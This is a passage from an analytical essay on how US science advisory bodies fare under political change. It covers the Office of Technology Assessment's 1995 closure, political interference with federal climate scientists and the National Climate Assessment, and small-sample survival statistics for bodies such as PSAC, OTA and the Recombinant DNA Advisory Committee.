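OTA's first political shift came in January 1981, when Republicans took over the Senate. It did little damage, and staff numbers held roughly steady through the decade. This was probably mainly because the House stayed Democratic, and the Senate could not have closed OTA without persuading the House. The board also helped, because Republicans had held half its seats from the start and so already had a say in OTA's studies and its choice of director. Ted Stevens of Alaska, a Republican who chaired the board, was still defending OTA in 1995. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) recounts that by 1991 a joint project of two Washington think tanks, one conservative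 and one more liberal, called OTA "highly credible" to both parties.

### The missile defence reports

OTA's worst quarrel, like PSAC's, was over missile defence. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the country from ballistic missiles. In April 1984 OTA published a background paper on whether lasers and similar weapons in space could shoot missiles down. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote it under contract. He concluded that the chance of success was too small for the public to count on or for the government to base policy on.

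The paper was not a full assessment and had not gone through the usual advisory panel. The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly, and the administration accused OTA of exposing defence secrets, a charge that Kunkle says did not hold up. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they told him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence. In the same Heritage paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes at length, the foundation praised OTA's quality controls in general and said that Congress needed independent analysis. It objected mostly to studies that the board had not requested or reviewed.

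A fuller report in 1985 was more balanced but still offered SDI's supporters little hope. A third report, in 1988, ran to about 900 pages in its classified version. It concluded that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles, and Democrats used it to argue for cutting the programme. That year Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on SDI "both pernicious and distorted".

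### 1995

A few conservatives tried and failed to end OTA's funding in 1993, the year Gibbons left to become Bill Clinton's science adviser. In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in four decades. Their campaign platform, the Contract with America, had promised to cut Congress's own spending. In December, Senate Republicans endorsed a package of cuts and the abolition of OTA. By March, AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reported that Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on Congress's budget, intended to end OTA's funding. Congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from that budget of $2.4 billion.

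OTA's board could do little about it. The House never formally appointed its members that year, so only the senators were serving. It was the House's turn to hold the chair, which would have gone to Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who strongly supported OTA.

The House bill reached the floor on June 21 with no money for OTA. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, moved to restore it. Houghton proposed changing Fazio's amendment to give OTA $15 million, about a third less than before, and to put it inside the Library of Congress. The House accepted Houghton's change but then rejected the amended version by a single vote. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that Democrats accused the Republican leadership of ignoring two of their members who were still trying to vote, and that an uproar followed. The next morning Dick Armey, the majority leader, said the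 vote had been proper but agreed to hold it again.

Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the bill, warned that the rescue would take $16.5 million from the Library and cut its cataloguing of new holdings by a quarter. He added that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed it (Congressional Record, 1995), but the House still approved the rescue.

| Date in 1995 | Chamber | Question | Result |
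|---|---|---|---|
| June 21 | House | Change the rescue to $15 million and a place in the Library | 228–201 |
| June 21 | House | Adopt the changed rescue | 213–214 |
| June 22 | House | The same question again | 220–204 |
| July 20 | Senate | Set aside the Senate rescue | 54–45 |

In the Senate, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, offered an amendment to save OTA. He also asked for $15 million, but proposed taking small amounts from GAO, the Capitol's maintenance accounts and the printing office, and nothing from the Library. His co-sponsors included Stevens and Hatch, who had helped drive Peterson out. Mack moved to set the amendment aside, and Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, joined him. Reid called OTA "a luxury", according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995).

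A conference committee had to reconcile the two bills. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) inferred from the floor votes that all but one of the likely Republican members seemed to oppose keeping OTA. On July 27 the conferees agreed to close it and set aside $3.6 million to do so. When their bill came back to the House in September, members had to accept or reject it whole, and few would vote down Congress's budget over one small office. Clinton threatened a veto, but only because Congress was funding itself before settling the rest of the federal budget.

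OTA closed on September 30. Most of its professionals stayed to the end, and its director, Roger Herdman, expected to issue 60 to 65 reports that year, up from the usual 50 or so. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reports that the staff photocopied some reports because there was no time to print them. They had to abandon several others, including one on protecting against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

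### Why Congress chose OTA

The need to save money does not explain the closure. OTA cost about $22 million a year, a ninth of the promised $200 million in savings, and the final bill was $114.7 million under the ceiling Congress had set. The bill cut a total of $205.7 million, and although keeping OTA at $15 million would have reduced that to slightly less than $200 million, Hollings had offered matching cuts elsewhere.

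As a symbol, OTA was worth much more. Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, argues that Congress picked it for its tiny budget, its low visibility and its lack of a constituency. Blair says much the same: the new majority could claim to have abolished an entire agency while cutting only 1% of the legislative budget. The rest of the bill supports them. GAO lost $75 million, more than three times OTA's whole budget, yet it stayed open. The Congressional Budget Office got more money and 13 more posts, because it had to estimate costs under a law that the new Congress had just passed. The majority was evidently willing to pay for experts when it had a use for their work. (The symbol did not work very well. The press mostly treated the closure as short-sighted, or as the end of one more congressional perk.)

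Blair gives even more weight to OTA's lack of support among ordinary members. Its supporters were the leaders of the standing committees. The 1994 election replaced many of them with people who had never used OTA, and new members did not know what it was. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told Leary. The rules that protected OTA from partisan requests thus also left it with few defenders.

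The votes fit this explanation only in part. The House had far more newcomers than the Senate, where only a third of the seats come up at each election, yet the House voted to keep OTA and the Senate voted to close it. The House vote may overstate OTA's support, since the row over the first count had embarrassed the Republican leaders. Still, OTA won 220 votes in a chamber with many newcomers. It lacked support among the few people who controlled the bill (Gingrich, Packard, Mack and the conferees), whom a body with a permanent appropriation could have ignored.

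Mack and Packard mostly argued that OTA duplicated work available elsewhere. Packard admitted that OTA had done good work but thought that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do it too. Mack told the Senate that Congress could get the information from outside sources, and that the computer had arrived without OTA's help. He cited a report on estimates of health spending, which he thought had little to do with technology. He also pointed out that OTA had never studied the superconducting super collider, a particle accelerator that was one of the largest scientific projects Congress had debated in years. Hollings replied, in the Congressional Record, that no committee had asked for such a study because the chairmen already favoured the project and did not want it studied. This was a fair answer to Mack, but it showed a weakness in OTA's design, since the office could be neutral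 about the questions it received and still miss one that powerful members preferred not to ask.

The Senate appropriations committee wanted to close OTA, but it disagreed that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. In its report, it rejected the House plan to move OTA's functions into the Congressional Research Service, because the two agencies worked so differently that a merger would harm the research service. GAO also differed from OTA, since it employed mainly auditors. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, noted that 4% of GAO's staff had doctorates, compared with 58% of OTA's.

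The complaint about speed had more merit. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House science committee, said that reports often arrived after Congress had decided, and Herdman conceded that this sometimes happened. Former staff reply that OTA mostly studied slow-moving problems that would come before Congress again, and that it gave interim briefings. The National Academies, which critics named as a substitute, were often slower. Even Walker thought OTA had done "a pretty decent job in some areas". Slowness was a reason to reform OTA, and Herdman had already begun doing so.

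The remaining explanation is a grudge over missile defence. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) says a political grudge killed OTA, and Granger Morgan, a former staff member, also thinks the SDI reports got it into trouble. The New Atlantis found that many leading Republicans considered OTA too liberal, though they rarely said so in public. Blair, a former manager who was there at the time, doubts the reports were the main cause. He has some reason to play down complaints about bias, but the record mostly supports him. Republicans controlled the Senate when the 1984 paper came out, and Congress raised OTA's staff limit from 139 to 143 for the fiscal year that began that October. In 1995 Curt Weldon, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, spoke up for OTA.

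Gingrich objected more broadly, calling OTA "a staff-driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats" and saying that it often gave Congress bad advice. He also thought that members should talk to scientists directly, as he regularly did. This argument has some force, because staff who choose the experts and frame the options can influence a decision without recommending anything, and a neutral tone makes this harder to notice. Richard Sclove, an advocate of more public participation in technology assessment, also thought that OTA's apparent objectivity obscured the value judgements in its studies.

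Blair answers that Congress already hears from plenty of scientists but struggles to know which of them to believe. He once told a congressman that someone buying a house needs an independent inspector. A member who phones scientists without help is poorly placed to check their claims independently, especially when two eminent scientists disagree.

On balance, OTA closed because the new majority wanted to abolish something and OTA was the easiest agency to abolish. The complaints about bias, speed and duplication long predated 1995, and OTA had survived them while the leaders of at least one chamber were willing to fund it. The complaints made the choice easier to defend, and old resentment of OTA probably made the majority's leaders more determined to close it after the House voted to save it.

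### A statute without money

The 1972 act is still in force, so Congress could reopen OTA by appropriating money and appointing a new board and advisory council. Supporters have repeatedly tried to get the money. In 2004 Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman and physicist, proposed $30 million for a similar centre at GAO and lost by 115 to 252, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). He later asked for $2.5 million for OTA itself and lost by 164 to 248. Supporters came closest in 2019, when the House included $6 million in its spending bill, but the final act left it out.

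Support has also narrowed to one party. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) traces a House bill to revive the office under a new name. The bill had 50 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican in the Congress that began in 2019. It had 31 co-sponsors in the next Congress and 11 in the one after, all Democrats. On May 2, 2025, 34 House Democrats wrote to the appropriations subcommittee to ask again for $6 million. At the end of that year, OTA had gone three decades without an appropriation.

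GAO took over part of OTA's work. Congress paid for a pilot study there in 2002 on using biometrics at the border, and GAO had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it created a science and technology team with 49 people and plans for up to 140. Between then and September 2025 it published close to 40 assessments, along with short explainers on subjects such as AI agents. Blair thinks GAO's version still lacks some of OTA's strengths, including its peer review and its access to expert staff and outside advisers.

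GAO's technology assessment work has a weaker legal basis than OTA had. As of 2020, Congress had given GAO no specific statutory authority for it, only instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. The work also depends on GAO's budget. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting that budget by about half, and GAO's head warned that he would have to curtail investment in science and technology. GAO said that it would keep the team.

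Several European parliaments set up similar offices while OTA was still open, including France's in 1983, Britain's in 1989 and Germany's in 1990. The British office began with donated money, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. Denmark's Board of Technology, known for bringing panels of ordinary citizens into its assessments, lost its state funding after 2011 and continued as an independent foundation.

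## Scientists inside permanent agencies: climate research in the US government

PSAC's members came to Washington for two days a month, and OTA's staff worked for an agency that only advised. Most federal climate scientists have ordinary long-term jobs in much larger organisations. NASA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the US Geological Survey also launch spacecraft, forecast hurricanes and monitor volcanoes, so a president who dislikes their climate research is unlikely to close them to end it and has to limit it in some other way.

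### What a career scientist has that an adviser lacks

Nixon could dismiss all of PSAC without giving a reason, but civil-service law protects most career scientists from being dismissed that way. Schedule Policy/Career has weakened this protection in the top grades, where many senior government scientists work.

Most science agencies also have a scientific integrity policy, a set of internal rules against political interference in research. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter et al., 2020) traces these policies to the presidency of George W. Bush, when thousands of scientists signed a letter of protest. Few agencies had a policy before 2011, but 28 federal bodies had one by the time of the study. Some policies let scientists talk to the public without political clearance, and some give them a final review of any agency statement that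 cites their work.

The policies mostly cover the conduct of career staff, who were seldom the problem. A Geological Survey scientist praised the agency's rules in a survey response quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science under President Trump* (2018), but added, "What happens at the political level is another story." A president can also rewrite the policies. In May 2025 Trump told agencies to undo the changes they had made to them under Biden and to put political appointees in charge of enforcement.

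The third protection covers the work itself. Congress has ordered the executive branch to produce certain scientific reports at fixed intervals, so a president who expects to dislike the findings is still supposed to have the reports produced.

### Hansen's 32 years

James Hansen's career at NASA shows how long a scientist can last in a permanent agency. He joined the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a NASA laboratory in Manhattan, in 1967 and became its director in 1981. He led it until he retired in April 2013, under five presidents and through three changes of party in the White House. By comparison, the science advisers who chaired PSAC served two and a half years on average.

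James Hansen was an awkward employee for most of that time. In June 1988, during a heatwave, he told a Senate committee he was 99% sure that the warming of recent decades was not a natural variation. His testimony put climate change on front pages across the country. In 2004 he said in a public lecture that he would vote against the sitting president. In 2011 police arrested him outside the White House at a protest against an oil pipeline, but he kept his job as head of his laboratory.

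Job protection did not guarantee him money or staff. By his own account, the Energy Department withdrew promised funding in 1981 after he published a paper predicting substantial warming, and he had to lay off five people. His government post also restricted what he could do. One reason he gave for retiring was that a government employee could not take part in lawsuits against the government over its climate policy. The institute also continued after he left, although in 2025 NASA gave up the lease on its building and had the staff work from home.

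Hansen was also unusually famous, which made him harder to punish than most of his colleagues. His case is better evidence of what is possible for a career scientist than of what is typical.

### Editing the text

Officials can weaken a scientist's position without dismissing anyone, and one of the simplest ways is to edit the scientist's testimony, as they did with Hansen. The White House budget office routinely reviews what agency employees plan to tell Congress. In May 1989 it added a passage to Hansen's written testimony saying that his conclusions about future droughts and storms were estimates from evolving computer models, not reliable predictions. Hansen objected unsuccessfully, then warned Senator Al Gore, who was holding the hearing and whose father had held the missile defence hearings twenty years earlier. Gore asked him about the passage in public, and Hansen said that it did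 not reflect his view. The White House press secretary conceded that an official "five levels down from the top" had made the change.

The edit backfired because Hansen was in the room to disown it. Philip Cooney's edits were harder to notice. Cooney, a lawyer who had worked on climate policy for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby, became chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality in 2001. He edited drafts of government climate reports by hand, and in one he inserted "significant and fundamental" before "uncertainties". A House committee later counted 294 edits by Cooney and his colleagues to the strategic plan for federal climate research that, in its view, either exaggerated the uncertainty or played down the human role in warming.

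The public learned of this only because Rick Piltz, who worked in the office that coordinated the reports, resigned in March 2005 and took copies of the drafts with him. The New York Times published the story that June. Cooney resigned within days and went to work for ExxonMobil. He told the House committee in 2007 that he had relied on a report by the National Academy of Sciences, and that commenting on drafts was part of his job. White House staff do review such documents, and each small addition about uncertainty can look reasonable on its own. Seeing the pattern requires comparing all the drafts, which almost nobody outside the government can do.

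### Controlling who speaks

In December 2005 Hansen gave a lecture calling for prompt cuts in emissions. NASA headquarters then told his institute that public affairs staff would review his lectures, papers, website postings and interview requests. One of these staff, a 24-year-old political appointee named George Deutsch, turned down a request from National Public Radio on the grounds that the network was too liberal.

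Hansen took the story to the New York Times in January 2006. Deutsch resigned within two weeks, after it emerged that he had not finished the degree listed on his CV. NASA's administrator issued a new policy that let scientists speak to the press. In 2008, NASA's inspector general concluded that the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in what it told the public between late 2004 and early 2006. He found no sign that anyone had interfered with the research itself or its publication in journals.

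So the officials controlled what reached the press but left the science alone, which may be why this went on for more than a year before anyone famous complained. Less prominent employees have fewer options. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the Interior Department flew the superintendent of Joshua Tree National Park to Washington to reprimand him after he tweeted about how climate change would affect the park.

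### Withdrawing support for a post

In 1997, the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, elected Robert Watson as its chair. Watson was an atmospheric chemist who had worked at NASA and in Clinton's White House. He spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions.

In February 2001, two weeks after George W. Bush took office, an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. When Watson's term ran out in April 2002, the State Department declined to nominate him again and supported Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Pachauri won by 76 votes to 49. American officials said it was time for a chairman from a developing country, and many of those countries agreed, so Watson might have lost anyway. The memo proves that ExxonMobil wanted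 him out, and the timing fits, but neither proves that the company's request was decisive.

Watson lost the post but stayed at the World Bank, where he was chief scientist, and later became a chief scientific adviser in the British government. The IPCC's next report, in 2007, was firmer about the human causes of warming than the one he had overseen.

### Moving people and closing panels

Joel Clement directed the Interior Department's policy analysis office and worked on the danger that melting permafrost and coastal erosion posed to Alaska Native villages. In June 2017 the department moved him to the office that collects royalties from oil, gas and mining companies, although he had no background in accounting. He was one of several dozen senior executives who received reassignment notices at about the same time.

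Senior executives accept when they take the job that they may be reassigned, and the law delays involuntary moves for only 120 days after a new agency head arrives. Civil-service law protected Clement's salary and rank, but it did not entitle him to keep working on the same subject. He filed a complaint, wrote about his case in the Washington Post, and resigned that October. The department's inspector general later reviewed the reassignments but could not determine whether they were legal, because the department had not written down its reasons.

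Outside advisers were even easier to remove. In August 2017 NOAA let the charter lapse for a fifteen-member committee that was working out how local officials and companies could use the National Climate Assessment. Its members regrouped with help from New York State and Columbia University and published their report as private citizens in 2019. In October 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred anyone with an EPA research grant from its advisory committees. The rule mainly removed university scientists and did not apply to people with industry funding. A federal court struck it down in 2020, but by then the agency had replaced many of the members.

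An administration can also leave posts empty. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that by June 2018 Trump had filled 25 of the 83 senior posts that the National Academy of Sciences classes as scientific appointments. Obama had filled 63 and Bush 51 within twelve months of taking office. Some career staff left voluntarily. Pasky Pascual, a data scientist and lawyer, left the EPA in 2017 after 23 years. He told Undark (2020) that even under Bush there had been "at least a desire to recognize science".

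### What the surveys can show

Cases like these become public when someone complains or leaks documents, so they cannot show how common such treatment is. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group that campaigns on climate and other issues, has tried to find out by surveying federal scientists every two or three years since 2005.

One of these surveys dealt specifically with climate, and *Atmosphere of Pressure* (Donaghy, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) reported the results. UCS mailed questionnaires to 1,630 climate scientists at seven agencies, and 279 (about 17%) returned them, according to the *UCS Climate Scientist Survey Text and Responses (Federal)*. Of those who replied, 150 said they had experienced political interference in the previous five years, and together they reported at least 435 incidents.

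The low response rate drew criticism at once. *Bad Research, Worse Reporting on Global Warming*, a column on the Fox News site, called the survey "breathtakingly bad science". At a Senate hearing a few days after publication, a senator replied that one case of tampering was too many. Neither response helps much in judging the numbers. Scientists with a grievance were more likely to fill in the questionnaire, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of all federal climate scientists had experienced interference. But even if none of the scientists who didn't reply had experienced any in the five years, the 150 would still make up 9% of everyone UCS wrote to. If their accounts are honest, at least that share experienced interference, which is too many to be a handful of isolated incidents.

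The 2018 survey was much larger, and the response was much worse. Goldman and colleagues, some of whom worked for UCS, sent invitations to 63,248 email addresses at sixteen agencies and got 4,211 replies, a rate of 6.7%. The rate at individual agencies ranged from 2% to 19%. Some of the addresses belonged to people who were not scientists, because several agencies would not supply staff lists. These are some of the main results, as percentages of those who answered each question:

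| Agency | Political interests hinder science-based decisions | Avoided climate change or the phrase, without orders to | Agency follows its integrity policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 83% | 31% | 46% |
| Interior Department agencies | 58% | 26% | 76% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 48% | 5% | 87% |
| NOAA | 42% | 16% | 79% |
| Food and Drug Administration | 32% | not asked | 80% |

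In the Union of Concerned Scientists' report on the same survey, 18% of respondents at agencies working on climate said they had been asked to leave the phrase "climate change" out of their work. At the National Park Service, 47% said so, though that was only 100 people.

The two publications seem to disagree badly on one point. The UCS report puts the share of EPA respondents who named political appointees or the White House as a main barrier to science-based decisions at 32%, while Goldman and colleagues give 60% for political appointees alone. The likely explanation is that respondents could pick up to three barriers, and that UCS calculated its percentages from all the barriers picked and not from the number of people. (Its figure for all agencies is 2,266 respondents, or "20 percent", but 2,266 is more than half of 4,211.)

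Goldman and colleagues say that the results do not represent federal scientists at large. They list several reasons, including that officials at the EPA, NOAA and the Fish and Wildlife Service told some staff not to take part. Comparisons over time are particularly unreliable. The share of EPA respondents who did not feel able to voice concerns without fear of retaliation rose from 24% in 2015 to 44% in 2018, but the number who gave this answer fell from 382 to 191 because far fewer people replied in 2018. Fear may well have grown, and may have kept some people from replying. It is also possible that unhappy staff were more likely than others to reply.

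The differences between agencies are better evidence. The same group asked scientists at each agency the same questions in the same weeks, so general dislike of Trump should have made the answers worse everywhere. Yet the answers from the Food and Drug Administration were favorable, and several of its scientists volunteered praise for their commissioner, a Trump appointee. Fear of retaliation there was lower than in 2006. The person in charge of an agency seems to matter about as much as the president does.

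*Getting Science Back on Track* describes a UCS survey of more than 46,000 scientists at six agencies in the autumn of 2022. The full report (2023) found that opinions on censorship and on political and business interference were still mixed under Biden, a friendlier president.

### A report that the law requires

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 created the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates climate research across the agencies. The act also requires the government to send the president and Congress a scientific assessment at least every four years, covering the effects of climate change on farming, energy, health and other areas, with projections for the next 25 to 100 years. This assessment, now called the National Climate Assessment, is a test case for whether a law can make a government produce advice it does not want.

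| Assessment | Published | President |
|---|---|---|
| First | November 2000 | Clinton |
| Second | June 2009 | Obama |
| Third | May 2014 | Obama |
| Fourth | November 2017 and November 2018 (two volumes) | Trump |
| Fifth | November 2023 | Biden |

The government has rarely kept to the four-year schedule, even under presidents who liked the report. The longest gap came under George W. Bush. His administration planned to replace the assessment due in 2004 with 21 reports on narrower topics, and Congress's auditors pointed out in 2005 that this did not meet the law's requirements. Three environmental groups sued in November 2006. In August 2007 a federal judge in California ruled that the deadline was binding and ordered the government to produce an assessment by the end of May 2008. The government published one on May 29, compiled largely from existing work.

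The statute worked, but enforcing it took a lawsuit and about three and a half years. By then Bush had less than eight months left in office, so his administration came close to avoiding the report altogether.

The law worked better for the fourth assessment. About 300 experts wrote its second volume while Trump, who had called climate change a hoax, was president. The report warned that some sectors of the economy could lose hundreds of billions of dollars a year by the end of the century. The White House released it on the Friday after Thanksgiving, when few Americans follow the news, and Trump said of its economic findings, "I don't believe it." His appointees do not appear to have altered the conclusions. Many of the experts were already at work when he took office, and the agencies' career scientists ran the reviews, so stopping the report would have required a deliberate and probably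 illegal decision.

The White House tried a different approach in November 2020, after Trump had lost the election. It removed the programme's executive director, Michael Kuperberg, and gave the job to David Legates, a climatologist who doubted that warming was dangerous. Legates had about two months before Biden took office, and Biden's administration brought Kuperberg back.

In April 2025, early in Trump's second term, NASA cancelled its contract with ICF, a consulting firm that supplied most of the programme's coordinating staff. MATR's *Trump Administration Names Climate Skeptic to Head Flagship Federal Climate Research Program* (2026), a digest of press coverage, puts the contract's value at $33.9 million. At the end of the month, the roughly 400 people writing the sixth assessment, most of them volunteers, got an email releasing them from their roles while the government reconsidered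 the report's scope. About two months later, the programme's website, which had hosted all the earlier assessments, went offline.

None of this required a change in the law. The 1990 act requires the government to publish a report, but it doesn't specify who must write it or how many staff the programme must have. The volunteers had no civil-service protection because they didn't hold government jobs. The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society quickly invited the volunteers to publish their work in a joint collection of journal articles. This preserves some of the science, but a city engineer can't cite journal articles as the federal government's position.

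### The Climate Working Group

In the spring of 2025, as other advisers were leaving, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked five researchers known for disputing mainstream climate science to write a review for the Energy Department. They were John Christy and Roy Spencer, who maintain a satellite temperature record in Alabama; Judith Curry, a climatologist; Ross McKitrick, an economist; and Steven Koonin, a physicist who had been an undersecretary in the same department under Obama. Koonin had been calling since 2017 for a "red team" of sceptics to challenge official climate reports, but Trump's first White House had decided against it.

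In their report, published in July 2025, they accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that most kinds of extreme weather show no long-term increase in the United States, that many climate models overstate the rate of warming, and that extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow. They concluded that warming "might be less damaging economically than commonly believed" and that aggressive policies against it might do more harm than good, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Wright said that he had not controlled what they wrote. The case for such a group is that official assessments depend on scientists who mostly agree, and that informed critics might catch errors that the usual reviewers miss.

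More than 85 scientists answered with a 459-page review, calling the report biased and full of errors and accusing the group of selecting studies that suited it and misreading others. In their own assessment, the National Academies found that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. The critics are right on the main points, which rest on a far larger body of research than five people could review in a few months. A red team might still have been useful if it had worked in the open and faced a reply before publication, but this one worked in secret.

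The Environmental Defense Fund and UCS sued in August 2025 under FACA's rules on open meetings and balanced membership. Wright disbanded the group within weeks. The department argued that this made the case moot. It also argued that the group's five members had only exchanged information with an official, which the law exempts. *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that on September 17 Judge William Young found that the group was an advisory committee under the act, but refused to issue an injunction.

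He then made the government hand over its records, which revealed at least 18 private meetings. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes emails from those records. In one, a political appointee told the group that its "exact charge" was to update the science behind the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases. The appointee also wrote that the EPA's team had asked for the document to carry the Energy Department's name.

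In his final judgment of January 30, 2026, Young ruled that the department had broken the law. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he considered disclosure of the records a sufficient remedy for the secrecy and dismissed the EPA from the case. He did not stop the government from using the report or keeping it online, and the department said it was pleased with this part of the decision.

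The EPA had cited the report 22 times when it proposed to repeal the endangerment finding, but it left the report out of the final repeal, two weeks after the judgment. The agency said in a footnote that it would not rely on the group "in light of concerns raised by some commenters", and it based the repeal on an interpretation of the statute instead. According to Harvard EELP's *Climate Brief*, the agency probably considered the scientific argument too risky to defend in court. In April 2025, one of the group's members had already sent the others an essay that he called a good explanation of why the administration might prefer to act "without a science paper".

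The five had access to a cabinet secretary, a clear assignment and a government that agreed with them. The policy went through without their report, so it is hard to argue that they caused it. The lawsuit probably made the report less useful, though the scientific rebuttals may have done so just as much.

### The sixth assessment in late 2026

In July 2026 the White House revived the Global Change Research Program under a new director, Matthew Wielicki, a former University of Alabama geochemist who calls himself a "professor in exile". Waldman (2026) reports in *The administration has a new climate change office* that Wielicki often criticises climate science on social media and had been asking his followers on X what the next assessment should include. When Waldman called him, Wielicki said he would like to talk about his work if the White House allowed it. The White House did not allow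 it and sent a statement instead. According to MATR, the White House said it wanted the programme to meet its legal duty after years of political influence, and gave no date for the sixth assessment.

The programme began with the previous assessment, the fifth. On August 25 it proposed an amendment that would add warnings that the report's worst-case projections are "implausible". SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026) notes that earlier in the year United Nations scientists had said something similar about a worst-case scenario.

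Kopp (2026), a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agrees in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* that the highest scenario is not a forecast. It assumes that by 2100 greenhouse gases will trap an extra 8.5 watts of energy per square metre of the earth's surface, and he cites an estimate that puts the chance of exceeding this at about 0.5%. But the fifth assessment already labels the scenario "Very High". Modellers also use it to study what would happen at 4°C of warming, which remains possible with lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Engineers similarly plan for unlikely floods. Kopp adds that the most optimistic scenario is even less likely than the highest one. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) point out in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that the amendment has no warning about this.

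Kopp wants the government to withdraw the amendment and address the question in the sixth assessment, which the statute requires. Other experts doubted that the proposal followed the federal rules for influential scientific documents, according to Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026). The public had until September 9 to comment. On September 21 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked the White House to remove Wielicki. *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Removal of Wielicki* (2026), from her office, calls him a climate science denier without training in the field. Her party was in the minority, so she could not require his removal.

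Before the dismissals, the government had planned to publish the sixth assessment in 2028. The legal deadline is November 2027, four years after the fifth. A lawsuit like the one in 2006 would be weak today because the government is not yet late. If it misses the deadline and the courts take as long as they did last time, a court-ordered report would appear around mid-2031, more than two years into the next presidency. Wielicki could also meet the deadline with his own report, since the act lets the government choose the authors.

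## How often posts and bodies survive, and what legal footing adds

Between them, PSAC and OTA survived four of five changes in party control (80%). PSAC survived both changes of party in the White House, in 1961 and 1969. OTA survived when Republicans took the Senate in 1981 and when Democrats won it back in 1987, but not when Republicans took both houses of Congress in January 1995.

Five cases are far too few to establish a rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for the chance of surviving a shift runs from about 28% to just over 99%, so the count is compatible with such bodies usually failing to survive a change of power or almost always surviving one. If the true chance were 28%, two such bodies would still survive at least four of five shifts about one time in forty. If it were just over 99%, they would fail at least once about as rarely.

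Even this is generous, because the calculation treats the five shifts as independent. OTA's evenly split board helped it in both 1981 and 1987, and 1987 was hardly a test, since the party that took over the Senate was the one that had mostly voted to create the office. PSAC also scores two out of two only because Nixon closed it between changes of party.

The people in charge had a different survival record from the bodies they ran. Neither of the science advisers in office when the White House changed party stayed on under the new president, but OTA's director, John Gibbons, kept his post through both changes in party control of the Senate.

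| Body | Changes of party | Body survived | Head stayed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSAC | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OTA | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Goddard Institute under Hansen | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These numbers are even smaller, but they fit what each job depended on, whether a president's personal choice, a board drawn from both parties, or the civil service.

People still write about PSAC and OTA largely because they closed and scientists were angry about it. An advisory committee that meets four times a year for decades and then changes its name gets little attention. Estimating how long science advisory bodies survive from these two closures will therefore probably make them seem more fragile than they are.

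### A committee that lasted 45 years

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) is a useful contrast. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up a committee on the risks. The NIH created the RAC that October. The committee helped write safety rules for laboratories that took NIH money, and later reviewed proposals to put altered genes into human patients.

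No statute required the RAC to exist. Health officials created it under their general power to appoint advisers, and once FACA's two-year limit applied, they had to keep renewing its charter. It still survived six changes of the president's party, in 1977, 1981, 1993, 2001, 2009 and 2017.

The committee came closest to abolition in 1996, when the official it advised, NIH director Harold Varmus, proposed to end it, partly because the Food and Drug Administration already had to approve gene therapy trials. After objections he kept a smaller committee, which could discuss trials in public but no longer approve them. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual trials, renamed it and widened its subject to new biotechnologies. The committee had lasted 45 years under its original name, but its function had shrunk considerably.

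Several things probably helped the RAC survive. Congress considered laws to regulate this research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, and biologists who preferred the NIH's rules to a statute had good reason to want a visible committee in charge of those rules. The RAC also gave the NIH a place to hold awkward arguments in public. It advised an agency head on a technical subject and, unlike PSAC, rarely got in the way of anything a president badly wanted.

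Adding the RAC's six shifts to the other five gives ten survivals out of eleven and narrows the interval to between 59% and nearly 100%. The higher rate is no more trustworthy, because the RAC is on the list for having lasted. When one extra case moves the rate this much, the rate mostly reflects the choice of cases. A better estimate needs a list drawn up by someone who didn't know which bodies would survive.

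### Do government agencies ever die?

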